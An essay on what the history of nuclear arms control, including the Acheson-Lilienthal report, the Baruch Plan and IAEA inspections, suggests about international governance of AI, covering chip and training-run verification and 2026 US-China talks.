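Altman has wavered on how much to restrain AI. In May 2025 he told the Senate that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) found very different from his testimony two years earlier. He moved back towards restraint in September 2026, when he supported Amodei's call to pace development.

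### Röhrlich's reply

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich starts from Altman's testimony. She teaches history at the University of Vienna and wrote *Inspectors for Peace*, a history of the IAEA. She thinks nuclear history has lessons for AI but is not a blueprint, and that people who use the comparison tend to simplify how nuclear control came about.

The first international nuclear authority opened more than a decade after the war, and several of the people involved had believed that nothing could stop the weapons from spreading. If an AI agency took as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it would open in about 2034. It might then have little to do at first. Most countries accepted inspection of all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

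The agency served purposes besides safety. President Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, as a way to share civilian technology while preventing the spread of weapons. Röhrlich argues that he also wanted to make nuclear development look legitimate despite its risks, draw public attention away from the bomb and shape the new world order. She writes that regulation is "also about claiming leadership". Altman's testimony fits this view, since he told Durbin that the United States should lead and "do things first". An executive who proposes an agency for his own technology also implies that its development should go ahead.

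Röhrlich says that people had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons arose from disagreements about where it was. Röhrlich therefore disputes the common claim, made by Klyman and Piliero among others, that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI does not. Klyman and Piliero describe reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from used fuel, as having no peaceful purpose, but France reprocesses fuel for its power stations. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited the uranium-235 in its enriched uranium to 3.67 per cent, a figure that had to be negotiated because the same centrifuges can go on to make bomb fuel. The lack of a natural line in AI is therefore not a reason to give up on drawing one, although AI's many uses would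 make the bargaining harder.

Finally, she points out that states adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their bombs, and those countries admit inspectors only to sites they have volunteered. An AI agency on the same pattern could inspect almost everyone except the United States and China, which build the most capable models. Rhodes overstated the International Atomic Energy Agency's powers when he told Patel that its inspectors could go anywhere without asking a government's permission. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large enrichment programme from them. Many countries have since accepted wider inspections, but each had to consent.

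### The plan for international ownership

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had warned Rotblat of an arms race, asked for international control a year before the first bomb test. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. He wanted a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study written with AI in mind, note that he gave no details of how countries would check on one another. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but in September the two leaders rejected his idea and agreed that someone should make sure he wasn't leaking secrets to the Russians.

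The detailed plan came in March 1946, in a report named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Lilienthal led a panel of consultants that included Oppenheimer, who taught the others the physics and shaped much of their thinking. The consultants assumed that inspection alone would fail, because an inspector visiting a country's own uranium plant would have to prove that the country was misusing it. If countries were forbidden to own such plants, the inspector would only have to show that one existed.

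The main parts of the plan were:

- A United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb fuel.
- It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the agreement broke down.
- Countries could run their own power reactors under licence, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs.
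- The United States would hand over its information, plants and bombs in stages.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing does not work, though experts at the time believed it did. The panel was therefore relying on a nonexistent technical line between safe and dangerous material, which further supports Röhrlich's argument.

Rhodes told Patel that this was the only plan anyone had devised that "makes real sense" for controlling nuclear weapons without a world government. He described it mainly as a system of open inspection, which leaves out the international ownership at its centre, but he explained its logic well. If a country secretly began to build bombs, the others would find out at the next inspection. They would then have perhaps six months or a year to try diplomacy, then conventional war, and finally bombs of their own. Everyone would know how to make bombs, and that knowledge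 would deter cheating even though nobody had any bombs.

Patel objected that the Second World War had lasted more than five years, so a war begun after an inspection might not stop the cheating country in time. Rhodes replied that the plan was meant to create delay, and compared it to storing warheads ten miles from their missiles, so that a launch would take hours instead of minutes. Delay helps, but it doesn't fully answer Patel, because a country that cheated successfully would still start with a lead. Rhodes also conceded that surveillance in 1946 was not good enough for the plan to work.

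### Baruch's version and its rejection

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and rewrote it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's new atomic energy commission that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment.

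The Acheson-Lilienthal report had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. His plan also returned mining to private companies. The Soviet Union would have had to allow a survey of its uranium at the start, while the United States could have kept making bombs until a late stage. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that America was asking to see both before it decided whether to keep playing.

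Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. On 1 July the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

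Rhodes puts much of the blame on Baruch, though he also thinks no major power would have accepted another's monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe are more pessimistic. They conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, because Stalin was already committed to his own bomb and many American officials did not want to give theirs up. They quote Gromyko saying 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have stopped work on the bomb. Inspections were also a problem that no wording could remove, because any thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bombers where to find the Soviet plants. Soviet fear of such an attack had some basis, since in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow a choice between accepting the Baruch Plan and having its atomic facilities bombed.

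### What Zaidi and Dafoe draw from it

Zaidi and Dafoe's most hopeful finding is that an idea that would normally seem naive can become official policy when people are frightened enough. In 1946 influential Americans seriously considered giving up the bomb, which no other country had. But Zaidi and Dafoe found much of the support shallow. Baruch and his advisers backed control only on terms that required America to give up little, and lost interest when the Soviets rejected those terms. Scientists greatly influenced the plan but spent much of their energy on a separate fight over who would run atomic energy at home. Zaidi and Dafoe advise experts to learn politics, and think supporters of control need allies who care mainly about national power.

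Zaidi and Dafoe also list reasons why AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development, its dangers are harder to picture, and an outsider can detect a nuclear test far more easily than a new model. Other differences make AI easier to control. The great powers knew less about each other in 1946 than they do today, and Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the powers' interests had been more directly opposed in 1946. That judgement looks less secure after five more years of rivalry over chips.

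The conflict between inspection and security could be worse for AI in one respect. An inspector at a uranium plant cannot easily leave with the uranium, but one with full access to an AI company's computers might be able to copy its best model. Governments would therefore need a way to check what a company is doing without having full access to its computers.

### What inspectors can count

IAEA inspectors work rather like auditors, verifying a country's declaration of how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. They measure samples, check seals and cameras, and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared material. They pay special attention to enrichment and reprocessing plants, because a bomb maker needs the product of one or the other. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a first bomb,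 and tries to detect the loss of that much before anyone can use it. But a large reprocessing plant can handle several tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1 per cent could hide the loss of several bombs' worth.

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to bomb fuel. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Inspectors could record chips' serial numbers and visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. They could also examine training runs, the long calculations that produce a model. Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, suggested in 2023 that chips could store occasional snapshots of a model during training. An inspector could rerun a short stretch between two snapshots to check whether the company had described its work truthfully.

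European law already presumes that a general-purpose AI model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold resembles the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium, but it will become outdated sooner. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, whereas programmers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Companies also adapt to thresholds. When the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, Nvidia designed versions of its chips for China that fell just within the limits.

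The parallel fails once a model exists, because people can copy software. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium moved to a secret site is missing from the declared one. If somebody steals a model by copying its weights, the original file stays in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The thief needs some chips to run the copy, but far fewer than the company needed to train it. Klyman and Piliero add that a little further training can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, and that anyone can download many models only one generation behind the best. Controls modelled on nuclear inspection would therefore have to work mainly before and during training.

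The postwar belief that the bomb depended on a single secret was mistaken, because a country that stole it would still have needed factories, materials and skilled people. It would be closer to the truth about AI, since someone who steals a model's weights has a nearly complete product.

### Did Hiroshima make control possible?

Klyman and Piliero write that nuclear governance was a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They hope governments will regulate AI without a similar catastrophe. Röhrlich calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

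Zaidi and Dafoe report that by late 1945, after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many people expected the next major war to wipe out cities, and they think this fear helped the Acheson-Lilienthal report gain support. But the bombings also led the Soviet Union to speed up its bomb project and Britain to restart its own. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959, two years after the IAEA opened. Niels Bohr, Vannevar Bush and James Conant had all proposed international control in 1944, before Hiroshima. Bush and Conant warned the Secretary of War that September that other countries could catch up within four years.

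The agreements that lasted owed more to later events and to self-interest. Rhodes links the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which both superpowers wanted to slow things down. The treaty also offered other countries help with nuclear power if they gave up the bomb. Swedish scientists told Rhodes they had abandoned their own bomb partly because two Soviet hydrogen bombs could have destroyed Sweden anyway.

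Röhrlich's objection is therefore sound, although Hiroshima probably helped win support for the later bargains. The objection also suggests that people should not count on an AI disaster to produce good rules. An accident might frighten governments into cooperating, but an attack that showed AI's power as a weapon might make them react as Stalin did.

### What the United States and China have agreed

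The talks between Washington and Beijing are much more modest than the Baruch Plan. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, in which the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Beijing calls it AI.

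On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention inspections or limits on what either country could build. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he also says that the United States will restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

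The United States and China are competing for leadership in the way Röhrlich describes. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has been offering developing countries help with AI and encouraging them to use freely available models. Like Atoms for Peace, his offer combines a promise to share the technology with an attempt to shape the rules.

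The closest nuclear precedent for the incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after slow exchanges of messages during the Cuban missile crisis. In 2024 Klyman and Piliero suggested another model, the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, under which each navy warns the other of dangerous manoeuvres. They thought governments could similarly warn each other of AI incidents or the start of large training runs. Bessent's account of the channel covers incidents but not training runs. Such a channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither government would learn from it what the other was about to build.
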